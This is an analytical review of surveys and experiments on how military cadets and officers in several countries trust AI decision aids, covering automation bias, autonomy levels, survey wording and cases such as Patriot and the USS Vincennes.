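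The philosophers' ethical concerns go beyond inaccurate targeting. In 2023, Sparrow and Henschke argued that future armies would be less like centaurs, with a person directing machines, and more like minotaurs, with AI directing people. On the podcast, Sparrow imagined a soldier at a checkpoint explaining that "a computer told me to be here", and thought this would make it harder to win over an occupied population. He also said that a computer cannot stand trial for war crimes or explain to a grieving relative why a son has died.

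Lushenko said that their research finds cadets can learn to trust and support minotaur warfare to a similar degree as AI for strategic decisions. The conjoint survey provides no evidence that cadets can learn this, because it included no training and each cadet took it only once. If he is right, though, the finding could be as worrying as it is reassuring, because an academy could teach cadets to trust an AI commander regardless of how well it performs.

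Sparrow proposes training people to consider that their instruments may be wrong, as airlines do, and to keep up the skills they need to check them. Lushenko described a class exercise at the war college in which one group planned without AI, another used it to check for gaps, and a third used it from the start. He concluded that experience and expertise allow people to reject bad output. He gave no measurements, but his conclusion is relevant to cadets, who have had the least time to gain either.

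### Generation is one explanation among several

Nobody assigned people at random to be cadets or colonels, and the two groups differ in many ways at once:

- **Age and generation.** University students are typically about twenty years younger than the senior officers and grew up with different technology.
- **Experience.** The senior officers had decades of service, and many are likely to have served during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Someone who has seen a strike hit the wrong house may read "moderate precision" differently.
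- **Responsibility.** Lushenko notes that senior officers manage how AI enters the force, and that military organisations encourage them to be conservative about it. Leaders who act on a machine's bad advice can also lose their commands, a risk that a student does not face.
- **Selection.** Students who choose officer training may be more willing to take risks than other people their age. The senior officers are the ones who stayed for a career and won promotion.
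- **Recruitment.** Lushenko found the senior officers at two colleges, one of which employs him, and the cadets in a national programme. Officers answering a colleague may have taken more care or been more guarded.
- **Timing.** The surveys were only a month apart, but in that month the war in Gaza dominated the news. An effect on trust in AI seems unlikely to be large.

The groups may also use the scale differently. If young people tend to tick "strongly trust" where older people tick "trust", the cadets' average would be higher even if both groups trusted the aids equally. This habit matters less when estimating the effects of individual features, because it raises a respondent's ratings of good and bad systems alike.

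Generation may not be the main cause. Lushenko himself cites a 2023 Ernst & Young report that found Generation Z, born from 1997 onwards, sceptical of AI. Brookings' *Policy, not PR, will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* describes graduates at several American universities booing speakers who praised the technology, and treats this as part of a wider pattern in surveys. If most of Generation Z distrusts AI, cadets who trust it are unusual, and selection or military life explains their trust better than their generation does. The comparison is loose, because a student who dislikes what AI may do to the job market could still trust a system that detects tanks.

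Lushenko (2026) found that trust varied with rank among the senior officers only to a limited degree, which he attributes to strong professional socialisation. This does not rule out a larger effect of seniority, because war-college students are already senior. The largest changes in trust may happen earlier, when a lieutenant first commands soldiers or a major first plans an operation. Lushenko leaves differences between generations to future research, and a survey of captains and majors would fill much of the gap between his two samples.

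A survey taken in a single year cannot separate age from generation, because everyone aged 20 was born at about the same time. Researchers would have to repeat the survey later, for example by questioning the 2023 cadets again in 2043, when those still serving would be colonels. If their trust had fallen to the level of the 2023 colonels, and the new cadets of 2043 were as trusting as the 2023 cadets had been, career stage would be the likely explanation. If the 2023 cadets were still unusually trusting, generation would be more plausible, although changes in the quality of AI over those twenty years could also have affected everyone's trust.

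*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys on the ethical acceptability of using AI in war, given to students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. Both groups were at about the same point in their careers, and two years is too short for a new generation of officers to come in, so a change in their answers would more likely reflect events or advances in AI than differences in age, seniority or generation.

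## Surveys of officers in other armed forces

Much of the research on officers outside the United States records their opinions of military AI but does not test what would change them. If 70 of 100 surveyed officers say a person should approve every strike, that result describes the wider officer corps only if the 100 resemble their colleagues. Researchers would need an experiment to find out whether human approval makes officers trust a system more.

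In his article on American war-college officers, Lushenko cites several studies from other countries. Two of them, from Britain and South Korea, are not about AI.

### A British study of human augmentation

According to Lushenko, research on senior officers at Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College suggests that attitudes to military AI may carry over between tactical, operational and strategic decisions in other countries too.

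*Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025), which he cites, is about raising a person's performance beyond the normal limits of the body or mind, for example with a drug that keeps a pilot alert. The team had earlier proposed nine ethical principles for this, including necessity, informed consent, privacy and respect for international law. They held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving personnel online to learn how important and appropriate people found the principles.

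The study is weak evidence that British officers judge AI in the same way at every level of war. A few of the principles resemble features that Lushenko varied, such as international oversight, and the participants may have discussed AI because augmentation can involve it. But an officer's view on whether soldiers must consent to changes in their own bodies is a poor guide to when that officer would accept a recommendation from software. The study also had only 43 participants. Even if they were a random sample, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

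*AI Won't Replace the General* (Alan Turing Institute, 2025) examines AI in British battlefield command through a literature review and interviews with defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI. The researchers identified problems such as technical limits, legal accountability and the role of private companies, and they expect AI to change how command posts work and how soldiers see themselves. Interviews like these can uncover worries that a questionnaire would miss, but they cannot show how common the worries are among officers or what would reduce them.

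### Finnish general staff officers

*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* is based on surveys of General Staff Officer Course students that Maija Turunen and Maria Keinonen of the Finnish National Defence University ran in 2023 and 2025. The students came from every branch of the armed forces and from the Border Guard. They had served for ten to fifteen years, which places them between the cadets and the senior officers in Lushenko's two American samples in experience. In total, 134 officers took part, or 69% of those invited, compared with 44.6% at West Point.

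Each officer rated six statements, three about AI and three about cyberwarfare, from 1 (fully disagree) to 5 (fully agree). About 68% also added an optional comment. Turunen and Keinonen asked the officers to assume that the law allowed what each statement described and that other NATO members had approved something similar.

One of the statements officers rated was that an advanced AI could run a limited, precisely defined operation by itself and give orders to soldiers. Many officers commented that decisions about lethal force must stay with people, who can be held responsible. Some would accept an order from an AI when there was practically no alternative to the action, and some would let it command autonomous systems but not humans. The ratings are hard to interpret because officers who would let AI command only autonomous systems had no obvious answer to give, and because "could" might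 mean either that AI will be capable of this or that it should be allowed to do it.

Several officers thought that limiting AI to routine data collection and monitoring would mean deliberately weakening their own forces. In autumn 2025, most respondents wanted to use AI as widely as possible and feared that restrictions would give the adversary the advantage. Turunen and Keinonen call this a significant change from 2023 but do not report a statistical test. If half of the 134 respondents answered in each year, a shift smaller than about 17 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

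The third AI statement comes closest to stated trust in a decision aid. Officers rated whether they could "directly rely on" an AI-generated common operational picture, the shared display of where friendly and enemy forces are. Some would trust it if the system had been thoroughly tested and they understood how it worked. Others thought it would often be better than a picture made by people, but still wanted a person to interpret it. Another group did not trust it yet but might in future.

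The first of these answers fits the West Point experiment, in which cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser was extensively tested. The Finnish officers raised testing in their own comments, so it probably matters to officers beyond West Point. However, the Finnish officers were predicting their own behaviour, whereas the experiment recorded what the cadets did.

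Turunen and Keinonen conclude that officers strongly support AI for demanding military tasks as long as a human remains involved. No survey statement tested that condition. It comes from the optional comments, and the third of officers who wrote none may have cared less about it. Turunen and Keinonen also say the officers want a human "on the loop", which usually means that a person supervises a system and can step in. But many comments asked for a human to have the last word, which is closer to a human "in the loop" who approves each decision. An armed force would build different systems for those two requirements.

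In a second Finnish study, *Perceptions of Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, 21st-Century skills, and Their Learning Methods*, Mononen and Pulkka surveyed 48 people on the same course and interviewed seven research staff. Participants rated AI the most useful of the new technologies on NATO's list. This rating does not measure trust, since a useful technology may still need constant checking.

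### Australian cadets and armed robots

The largest of these surveys of future officers took place in early 2019 at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report answers from more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen, nearly all aged 18 to 24. The cadets rated how willing they would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission". The robots had four levels of independence:

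- When a human controlled every function, about 94% of cadets were willing or somewhat willing.
- When the robot could perform some preprogrammed functions by itself, about 87% were.
- When it could make preprogrammed decisions to use force within set areas, 51.7% were.
- When it was fully autonomous, only 13.2% were willing without reservation.

About 47% of cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with fully autonomous weapons (41.9% in the navy, 48.2% in the army and 50% in the air force), so the figures do not support Galliott and Wyatt's conclusion that a significant majority would refuse. The total passes half only if unsure cadets count as unwilling. Galliott and Wyatt count them that way in a note on the third scenario, where they describe unsure army cadets as expressing discomfort. They also write that army cadets were the most opposed in all four scenarios, which conflicts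 with the higher air force figure, so one of the numbers may be wrong.

The fall in willingness is still large. The same cadets answered about every level, so differences between people cannot explain it. But Galliott and Wyatt do not mention randomising the order, and a list that runs from remote control to full autonomy may encourage respondents to choose a point at which to become unwilling. Randomly assigning one level to each cadet would have avoided this.

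The cadets also rated the importance of ten benefits and thirteen risks. Between 83% and 89% considered it important that robots might reduce harm to Australian forces, allies or civilians, but fewer than 12% said the same about enemy combatants. Accuracy was an important concern for 86%, safety for 83% and loss of human control for 75.5%. Only 59.4% rated accountability as important, whereas the Finnish officers often mentioned responsibility. However, the Finns had commanded people, and the cadets were still preparing to.

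Importance ratings let respondents call everything important, a weakness that conjoint experiments avoid. Most of the Australian cadets rated every risk as important or somewhat important. They gave similar weight to protecting soldiers and civilians, whereas civilian casualties affected the American officers' ratings far more than soldiers saved did. The two groups' priorities might differ, or the Australians might have shown the same priorities as the Americans if asked to weigh soldiers against civilians in a single rating.

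Several publications draw on this survey. Galliott and Wyatt used it again in *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes* (2021), which examines cadets' views on the main debates about autonomous weapons. *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems* (Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka, 2021) also uses a survey of cadets at the academy, apparently the same one. Together, these publications are one piece of evidence about Australian cadets in 2019, before the release of ChatGPT.

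### Dutch and Korean studies that Lushenko cites

Lushenko contrasts his results with research claiming that service members defer uncritically to machines. He cites Ilse Verdiesen's 2017 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, as an example. Verdiesen compared how people saw an autonomous weapon and a drone with a human operator. According to the abstract of the 2021 book version, her participants were military personnel and civilians at the Dutch defence ministry, so they were not all officers.

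*Moral values related to autonomous weapon systems* reports that a military sample and a civilian sample both attributed more agency, meaning the capacity to think and plan, to autonomous weapons than to human-operated drones. Both groups were also more anxious about the autonomous weapons. These results are not evidence of deference to machines, because believing that a machine can plan is different from obeying it, and anxiety seems more likely to make people cautious. Verdiesen may discuss deference elsewhere in the thesis.

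Lee and Zo (2017), in *Assimilation of military group decision support systems in Korea*, surveyed 248 current and former users of the Army Tactical Command Information System, which South Korean units have used since 2006. The system passes intelligence and battlefield reports between units and helps commanders make decisions. Lee and Zo describe it as a group decision support system, not as AI, and its users are not necessarily officers.

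Lee and Zo examined how thoroughly the army had adopted the system. Institutional pressure, broadly the pressure on people from their organisation and its surroundings to use something, was most strongly linked to how users took up its features. In a related doctoral dissertation, *The assimilation of military GDSS* (2016), leaders' belief in the system was linked to how people took up its features, while leaders' own participation was linked directly to how fully the organisation adopted it.

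The Korean findings are correlations between questionnaire answers. An enthusiastic user might report both more use and more encouragement from superiors, even if encouragement had no effect. Still, the findings suggest that soldiers may use a decision aid because their commander expects it, whatever they think of its accuracy. Questions about trust leave out this motive.

### Where there are experiments

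| Country | Who took part | What they judged | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 134 general staff students | AI in military tasks | Opinions |
| Britain | 43 serving personnel, plus focus groups | Human augmentation | Opinions |
| Australia | More than 800 cadets | Robots at four levels of autonomy | Opinions on fixed scenarios |
| Netherlands | Military and civilian samples | Autonomous weapon and human-operated drone | Comparison of two descriptions |
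| South Korea | 248 system users | A command system in service | Correlations |
| Israel | 2,015 military personnel | Replica of a targeting aid | Experiment |

These studies provide only descriptive evidence for Finland, Britain, Australia and South Korea. The Dutch comparison identifies an effect of autonomy only if respondents were randomly assigned a weapon to read about and the descriptions differed only in autonomy. The Israeli experiment found strong algorithm aversion and is the largest test described here of soldiers' reliance on AI. Marchand and colleagues' French-language comparison of novices and experts is also an experiment.

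A descriptive survey can be better than an experiment for estimating what a group thinks. The Finnish researchers got responses from most of the students they invited, so their results are a good guide to what students on those courses thought. Lushenko can identify what raised and lowered trust among the American officers he surveyed, but he recruited those he could reach, so their average trust is a poor guide to the average in the US officer corps.

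### Whether officers want a human to make the final decision

In every force surveyed, officers or cadets were more reluctant about systems that gave people less control. American war-college officers trusted fully autonomous systems less than those that left a person some control. Australian cadets were much less willing to deploy with fully autonomous systems, and Dutch military personnel were more anxious about them. In their comments, Finnish officers objected to machines deciding on lethal force.

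This agreement is fairly convincing because it appears in such different surveys. But respondents agreed that humans should keep some control, which is a weaker position than requiring a human to approve every strike. In the third Australian scenario, the robot used force by itself within limits that people had set, and half the cadets were still willing to deploy with it. Some may have felt that setting the limits was enough control.

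### Whether they trust AI more for non-lethal tasks

Only the American conjoint experiment isolates the effect of a system's purpose, because Lushenko's software assigned purpose independently of level of autonomy. Officers rated intelligence systems 0.07 higher than strike systems on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the Australian results, cadets' willingness fell from about 87% to 51.7% once the robot could decide to use force. This looks like much stronger evidence, but the robot gained a weapon role and more independence in the same step, so cadets may have disliked the force, the independence or the combination. To separate these, researchers would also need to ask about a robot that decides independently where to carry supplies and one that fires only when a person tells it to.

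Officers in the Finnish survey who rejected limiting AI to routine tasks were expressing a view on what the armed forces should allow, which is different from how much they trust AI. An officer could want AI in combat because Russia will use it there and still trust it more to sort sensor data. In Israel, military personnel were especially averse to algorithmic advice when a strike risked high collateral damage. This suggests that the stakes affect reliance, but every task in that experiment concerned targeting, so it doesn't show whether reliance differs between lethal and non-lethal uses.

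### Whether knowledge of AI goes with trust

Turunen and Keinonen write that the Finnish, American and Australian studies all found that trust in military AI grows as officers understand how it works. Their own survey did not test this, because they calculated no correlations and did not measure what each officer knew. Their evidence is that officers said they would trust a system more if they understood it. Galliott and Wyatt similarly recommend that the academy familiarise cadets with autonomous systems, but they did not compare cadets with more and less experience.

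Knowing about AI can also mean either understanding a particular system or being familiar with AI in general. A Finnish officer who wants to understand a system's logic is talking about that system, whereas the AI background index behind Horowitz and Kahn's hump-shaped curve measures general knowledge and experience of AI. An officer could score highly on the index without knowing how her headquarters' software ranks targets. Understanding that software might also make her trust it less, if she learned that it relied on old maps.

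Turunen and Keinonen also note that both Finnish and American officers saw adversaries' use of AI as a key reason to develop it. In Lushenko's conjoint experiment, though, whether an adversary had the system made no clear difference to trust. The two results are compatible, because officers can think an arms race makes a technology necessary without thinking the technology is more reliable.

### How wording limits the comparison

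The Capgemini Research Institute (2026), a consultancy's research arm, surveyed 555 active-duty personnel in several European forces in October 2025. On average, 90% agreed that human-machine teaming would drive battlefield advantage over the next ten years, with national figures from 82% to 95%. Because the question was about what would win wars, the answers don't directly measure trust in AI. The respondents were also not all officers.

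An officer can appear enthusiastic or sceptical about AI depending on the survey question, even if her opinion stays the same. A hypothetical major who wants AI to find targets, insists that a person approve each strike, and expects Russia to automate quickly would agree with the Capgemini statement and appear enthusiastic. She would appear sceptical when she rejected the Finnish statement about AI giving orders, and enthusiastic again when she rejected the one about routine tasks. In the Australian survey, she would deploy with a robot that performs preprogrammed functions but not with a fully autonomous one.

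The effect of wording can be large. Galliott and Wyatt describe a 2016 study in which Horowitz found that Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% when the weapons were described as protecting US soldiers and being more effective than remotely operated ones. A 21-point difference between two countries' surveys could therefore come entirely from what respondents read. Surveys that ask different questions are also hard to compare. In Australia, 47% of cadets were unwilling to deploy with fully autonomous robots, while 59% of civilians opposed autonomous weapons in another 2019 survey. These figures don't show that cadets are more favourable than civilians, because someone may oppose a weapon and still be willing to serve beside it.

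Even a single word can affect survey answers. A few Australian cadets (3.3%) were unwilling to deploy with a robot under complete human control, a description that would fit the remotely operated gun turrets already in service. The researchers think these cadets were reacting to the question's description of the robot. Translation adds to the problem because some words have more than one relevant meaning. The Finnish verb *luottaa* can mean either to trust or to rely on, so a Finnish questionnaire would need different wording to distinguish the two.

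### What a shared survey would need

To compare forces properly, researchers would have to give officers in each country the same description of one aid, such as software that labels aircraft as friendly or hostile, with a stated testing record and a person who approves each engagement. They would then vary those features at random, and would also need to set the same legal background everywhere. The Finnish officers had to assume that the law and NATO allies allowed the system, whereas Lushenko varied the level of regulation.

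Trust, support and expected accuracy need separate questions. "Out of 100 aircraft, how many would this system label correctly?" is easier to translate than a question about trust, and researchers can compare the answer with the system's real accuracy. Every officer could also rate the same two or three descriptions, to help researchers account for national differences in how people use rating scales. If Finns rated all of these half a point lower than Americans, researchers could suspect that Finns were stricter raters and adjust for it.

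Isolating the effect of nationality would require respondents at similar career stages who answered in the same year. A comparison of Australian cadets surveyed in 2019 with Finnish officers surveyed in 2025 can't separate that effect from those of seniority and six years of progress in AI.

Finally, comparing countries would require more officers from each than Lushenko surveyed. With nearly 100 officers, the effect of precision in that survey had a standard error of about 0.023. Researchers would need roughly 330 officers from each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between two countries' effects, which is about half the size of the precision effect itself. At the Finnish response rate, they would have to invite nearly 480 people from each, or about five courses of the size that Turunen and Keinonen surveyed. Small armed forces would have to collect answers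 over several years or include officers from outside the staff college.

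## Whether survey answers predict what officers do with a real system

Commanders need to know what officers will do with an AI aid, but even a large survey with the same questions in every country would record only what officers say about one. Few studies have measured both in the same people. The available evidence suggests that general trust in AI poorly predicts who will follow bad advice, and accidents with older automated systems suggest that orders and training can outweigh personal opinion.

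### Trust scores and mistakes at West Point

The results in Kahn and colleagues' West Point paper give little support to its claim that measuring trust helps identify a person's baseline susceptibility to automation bias. Cadets had a slightly higher average trust score than civilians (0.61 versus 0.59) but followed the algorithm's wrong advice less than half as often.

The researchers also tested whether a respondent's trust score predicted this mistake, using 870 easier rounds in which the algorithm was wrong. The coefficient was 0.071 (standard error 0.116). The variables seem to be scaled so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. If so, respondents whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 7% higher odds of following wrong advice, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% lower to 35% higher. In the paper's simpler linear model, the same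 difference in trust adds 0.9 percentage points (interval about −1.8 to +3.6), compared with a gap of 10.5 points between cadets and civilians.

These figures make a strong link between trust and mistakes unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. If the true effect were at the top of the interval, someone well above average in trust would make the mistake about seven percentage points more often than someone well below average. That difference would matter because the overall rate was only about 16%.

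The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting a link. On average, respondents received wrong advice from the algorithm in only about 1.1 of the five easier rounds, and more than a quarter probably never received any. The researchers could therefore observe how most respondents reacted to wrong advice no more than once.

The wording of the questions may be a bigger problem. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that general attitudes predict particular acts poorly, and that questions about the act itself do better. One of the seven statements was about whether organisations use AI unethically, and an officer's view on that has little to do with whether she will change her mind about a wing tip. Answers to the statement closest to the task, about whether AI is more accurate than humans, did match the difference in conduct, since cadets were the more sceptical group. With only two groups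 to compare, this is only a hint that narrower questions would predict better.

### Checking survey choices against real votes

Political scientists have checked conjoint answers against real decisions, though in a setting far from the military. Some Swiss towns used to hold referendums on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, asked people to judge hypothetical applicants and compared each attribute's effect on their answers with its effect on the actual votes. The best design showed respondents two applicants side by side, and its estimates were on average within 2 percentage points of the effects in the referendums.

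This is impressive, especially as the survey took place years after the votes. But MIT News slightly overstated the result by reporting that the method came within 2 points of real-world outcomes. The researchers matched the effects of applicants' attributes, which is different from predicting how many applicants would succeed. A survey could correctly estimate how much an applicant's origin matters and still greatly overestimate everyone's chances.

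If the same were true of officers, Lushenko's war-college survey could accurately measure the 0.09 increase in trust from international regulation without accurately measuring how much officers trust any given system. It would then help predict which of two aids they would prefer, but not how often they would accept either one's advice.

Survey answers may also match real behavior less closely for officers than for Swiss voters. The voters' real task closely resembled the survey, because they read a short description of a stranger and voted yes or no. The nearest military equivalent is a staff officer who compares written summaries of several systems and recommends one for purchase. An operator with a live recommendation on the screen is doing something quite different. Lushenko also showed officers one system at a time, but surveys that show options side by side have the best record of matching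 real behavior.

Using a real system also has consequences that answering a survey does not. In psychology, the *theory of planned behavior* holds that people's intentions guide their actions to the extent that they control those actions. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* draws on this theory to argue that stated intentions should predict conduct less well when people have little control or face high personal risk. Officers at war often face both conditions, since a superior may decide whether they use the system and they may be blamed for the result. The same article describes *hypothetical bias*, the tendency to answer differently when nothing depends on the answer.

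Nobody appears to have run the equivalent of the Swiss test on officers. That would require recording their ratings of a system before their unit received it, then observing how often the same officers accepted its recommendations.

### Cadets who took advice from a robot

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to this question. It followed 62 American military cadets, average age 19, for three months and randomly assigned each to work with a robot or a human assistant in a command-and-control simulation that was part of a course. The assistants helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and checking targets.

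At the end, each cadet answered a question about an imaginary war, with five options. These ranged from all the soldiers and no civilians dying (about 6 million deaths) to all the civilians and no soldiers dying (about 4 million). After choosing, the cadet read a written recommendation from the assistant to minimise total deaths and chose again. The assistant then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and the cadet made a final choice.

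| | Robot assistant | Human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 41 | 21 |
| Changed their choice after the first advice | 20 (49%) | 10 (48%) |
| Of those, changed again after the opposite advice | 18 | 10 |
| Mentioned trust or delegation in their first explanation | 8 (20%) | 3 (14%) |

Many cadets who worked with the robot wrote that it had no moral authority. As one put it, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet the robot's advice changed about as many choices as the human adviser's. Tossell and colleagues conclude that the type of adviser affected how cadets justified their choices but had little effect on what they chose. A survey asking these cadets whom they trusted for moral advice would probably have led researchers to expect the human to have clearly more influence.

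The comparison is rough, because cadets who distrusted the robot may have been among the half who ignored it. The groups were also so small that the true difference between robot and human could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. No group chose a second time without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds just by thinking again. That probably doesn't explain most of the changes, because in the second round of advice every cadet who moved went in the direction the assistant had recommended.

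The influence did not last long. About two thirds of cadets ended with their original choice, 19 ended up more protective of civilians, and only one ended up less so. The cadets' own values seem to have limited how far advice could sway them. These values would be worth asking about in a survey, perhaps more than trust in machines.

### Mock drone strikes at a Belgian academy

Researchers in Belgium and France have tested military participants on a task with more obvious stakes. Salatino, Prevel and Caspar (2024) presented it in *Fire! Do Not Fire!* as a new way to study how autonomous systems affect moral decisions. The participant plays a drone operator who must decide whether to attack a group of enemies, given the risk to civilians, allies and infrastructure.

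In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets made decisions with no AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. They reported feeling less responsible for their decisions when they worked with either AI.

A second version tested time pressure. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, gave 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels either 4 or 15 seconds for each decision. They expected participants to rely on the AI more when they had less time. Participants attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of the cases where it clearly was not, and 60% of the morally difficult cases. They report no effect of the time limit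 or the AI on these rates.

But the attack rate is a poor measure of reliance. If the AI recommends attacking in half of the difficult cases, a participant who always obeys it will attack in half of them, and so will one who ignores it and attacks half the time. To measure reliance, the researchers would need to count how often participants agreed with the advice or changed their minds because of it, and they report neither. Their suggestion that time pressure may have led to overreliance therefore goes beyond their results.

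Participants did report feeling slightly less responsible when they had AI or less time. On a scale from −100 (not at all responsible) to 100 (fully responsible), the average rating fell from 75.2 without AI to 69.1 with it, and from 73.3 with 15 seconds to 70.8 with 4 seconds. These drops are statistically significant but cover only about 3% and 1% of the scale. It is also not known whether an officer who feels slightly less responsible accepts more bad advice.

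### Soldiers with real equipment

A US Army laboratory has come closest to watching soldiers use the systems they rate. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six events. The first was a tabletop wargame with 13 soldiers that added armed robots to the force in stages. Others included a virtual battlefield, exercises against an opposing force, and live trials of an armed drone and a four-legged robot with a gun. The soldiers filled in trust questionnaires, and at some events they also wore audio recorders and body cameras.

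The questionnaire asked soldiers to compare AI with a "battle buddy" in situations such as providing covering fire. The researchers checked it with factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. Three groups made sense: whether the system followed the mission plan and worked properly, whether it was dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth did not, because questions that were positive about trust counted negatively toward it. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

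The researchers published before they had finished analysing the recordings, so there is no result yet on whether the soldiers' ratings matched their conduct. Written scenarios rarely include equipment failures, but the trials did. The drone trial ended when all three drones had failed. The robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it completed a round of practice. A soldier's trust after such failures may have little to do with how she rated a description of the system beforehand.

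### The Israeli experiment and reports from Gaza

Israel is a rare case where an experiment can be compared with accounts of a similar system in use, and the two seem to conflict. The main finding of the experiment, on 2,015 Israeli personnel, was algorithm aversion. But a passage from the same paper, quoted by a reader of Schneier's blog, cites reports about Lavender, a system that identified more than 37,000 targets early in the Gaza campaign. According to those reports, operators came to trust Lavender so much that many approved its suggestions very quickly.

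Participants may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. That would explain the conflict, since an officer under observation has good reason to look careful. The early reports may also have been wrong. Kahn and colleagues think they probably were, at least in claiming that operators had only seconds to decide. They argue that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. If so, commanders' policy on acceptable error could have led operators to give fast approvals even if they were individually sceptical.

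### Patriot and the USS Vincennes

The strongest evidence that policy can outweigh personal opinion comes from two air-defence systems much older than current AI, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, can identify them automatically, and can fire without human input if operators choose that mode. In their 2024 brief on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services used them.

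The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because crews have very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Critics later said that the training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people were killed. In some of the incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the shot at a wrongly identified target, an error of commission like the one the cadets could make.

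A survey of Patriot crews in 2002 might well have found high trust, since the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. But a crew member who privately doubted the system and still followed the drill would have behaved the same way as one who trusted it. In that case, the Army's guidance would have predicted conduct better than the survey.

The Navy leaned towards human judgement. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode. But the crew of the *Vincennes* reported the Iranian airliner as a descending military aircraft, although AEGIS correctly showed a climbing civilian one. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit the USS *Stark* a year earlier.

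The *Vincennes* is an uncertain example of algorithm aversion. In the West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected the system's output, but in the brief they write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If the crew misread the display under stress, they did not decide to distrust it, and no question about attitudes to automation would have predicted the mistake. The evidence about training is also indirect, because the Navy manual quoted in the brief dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown. It may describe long-standing practice, or the Navy may have written it in response to the disaster.

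Both cases are known because they ended in deaths, so we can't tell from them how often crews used the systems well. But they show that crews can make opposite mistakes with similar automation.

### Conditions that the surveys leave out

Respondents in these surveys sat at a screen, usually alone and in no danger. The evidence on how these conditions distort their answers is stronger for some of them than for others.

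Salatino and colleagues cite two civilian experiments on time pressure. In one, people screened luggage X-rays in either 4.5 or 9 seconds and agreed with many of the software's wrong recommendations. In the other, people who had 12 seconds instead of 25 to assign unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of the automation's errors. Unhurried surveys may therefore understate how often officers follow wrong advice. Fear is different from time pressure, however, and the frightened crew of the *Vincennes* ignored correct information. The evidence suggests that stress makes people use an aid less accurately, but it does not establish whether they rely on it more or less.

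The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, whereas officers in an operations centre may work through the night. A tired officer might check the software's recommendations less and approve more of them, or fall back on old habits and ignore them. None of the experiments on military participants described here tested either possibility.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, people doing a mock drone-strike task received random advice from a robot, and their accuracy fell by about 20%. They were more reluctant to reverse a judgement that someone was a civilian ally than one that someone was an enemy. The researchers suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm more than bad advice to hold back. Consistent with this, the Israeli experiment found stronger aversion in high-collateral strikes. If real deaths strengthen this caution, surveys will overstate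 how readily officers accept a recommendation to strike. Both studies only simulated deaths, so the size of the error is unknown.

Military rules can require users to rely on a system whether or not they trust it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from an aircraft carrier. The Navy instructs them to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch because the flight computer sets a safer angle than they would, so even a pilot who distrusts the computer relies on it. A survey of personal attitudes will understate reliance where rules require it and overstate it where rules forbid it.

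Orders may also change how people feel about their decisions. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* reports an experiment in which military and civilian participants either chose freely whether to give someone a painful shock or were ordered to do so. The researchers measured participants' sense of responsibility, but no machine gave advice. In a similar experiment, researchers could order half of a group of officers to follow a decision aid unless they could state a reason to reject it, then count how many wrong recommendations each half accepted.

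A strike decision usually involves several people. A second reviewer may catch a mistake that the first one missed, or each may assume that the other has checked. The surveys cannot show which is more common, because every respondent decided alone. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest experiments on teams, though mainly to test the effect of standard procedures.

### How quickly the findings age

The main surveys date from 2022 to 2025, when AI chatbots became common. Changes in the aids are probably a greater problem for anyone using the results than people's growing familiarity with AI.

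The aircraft task imitates a narrow classifier, which gives one of two answers that a respondent can often check in seconds. A language model asked to draft a plan produces pages of text, and it can be right about a river crossing but wrong about the fuel needed to reach it. An officer can accept one paragraph, rewrite another and ask for a third option. If she starts from the model's draft, she has no first answer to switch from, so researchers cannot calculate a switching rate.

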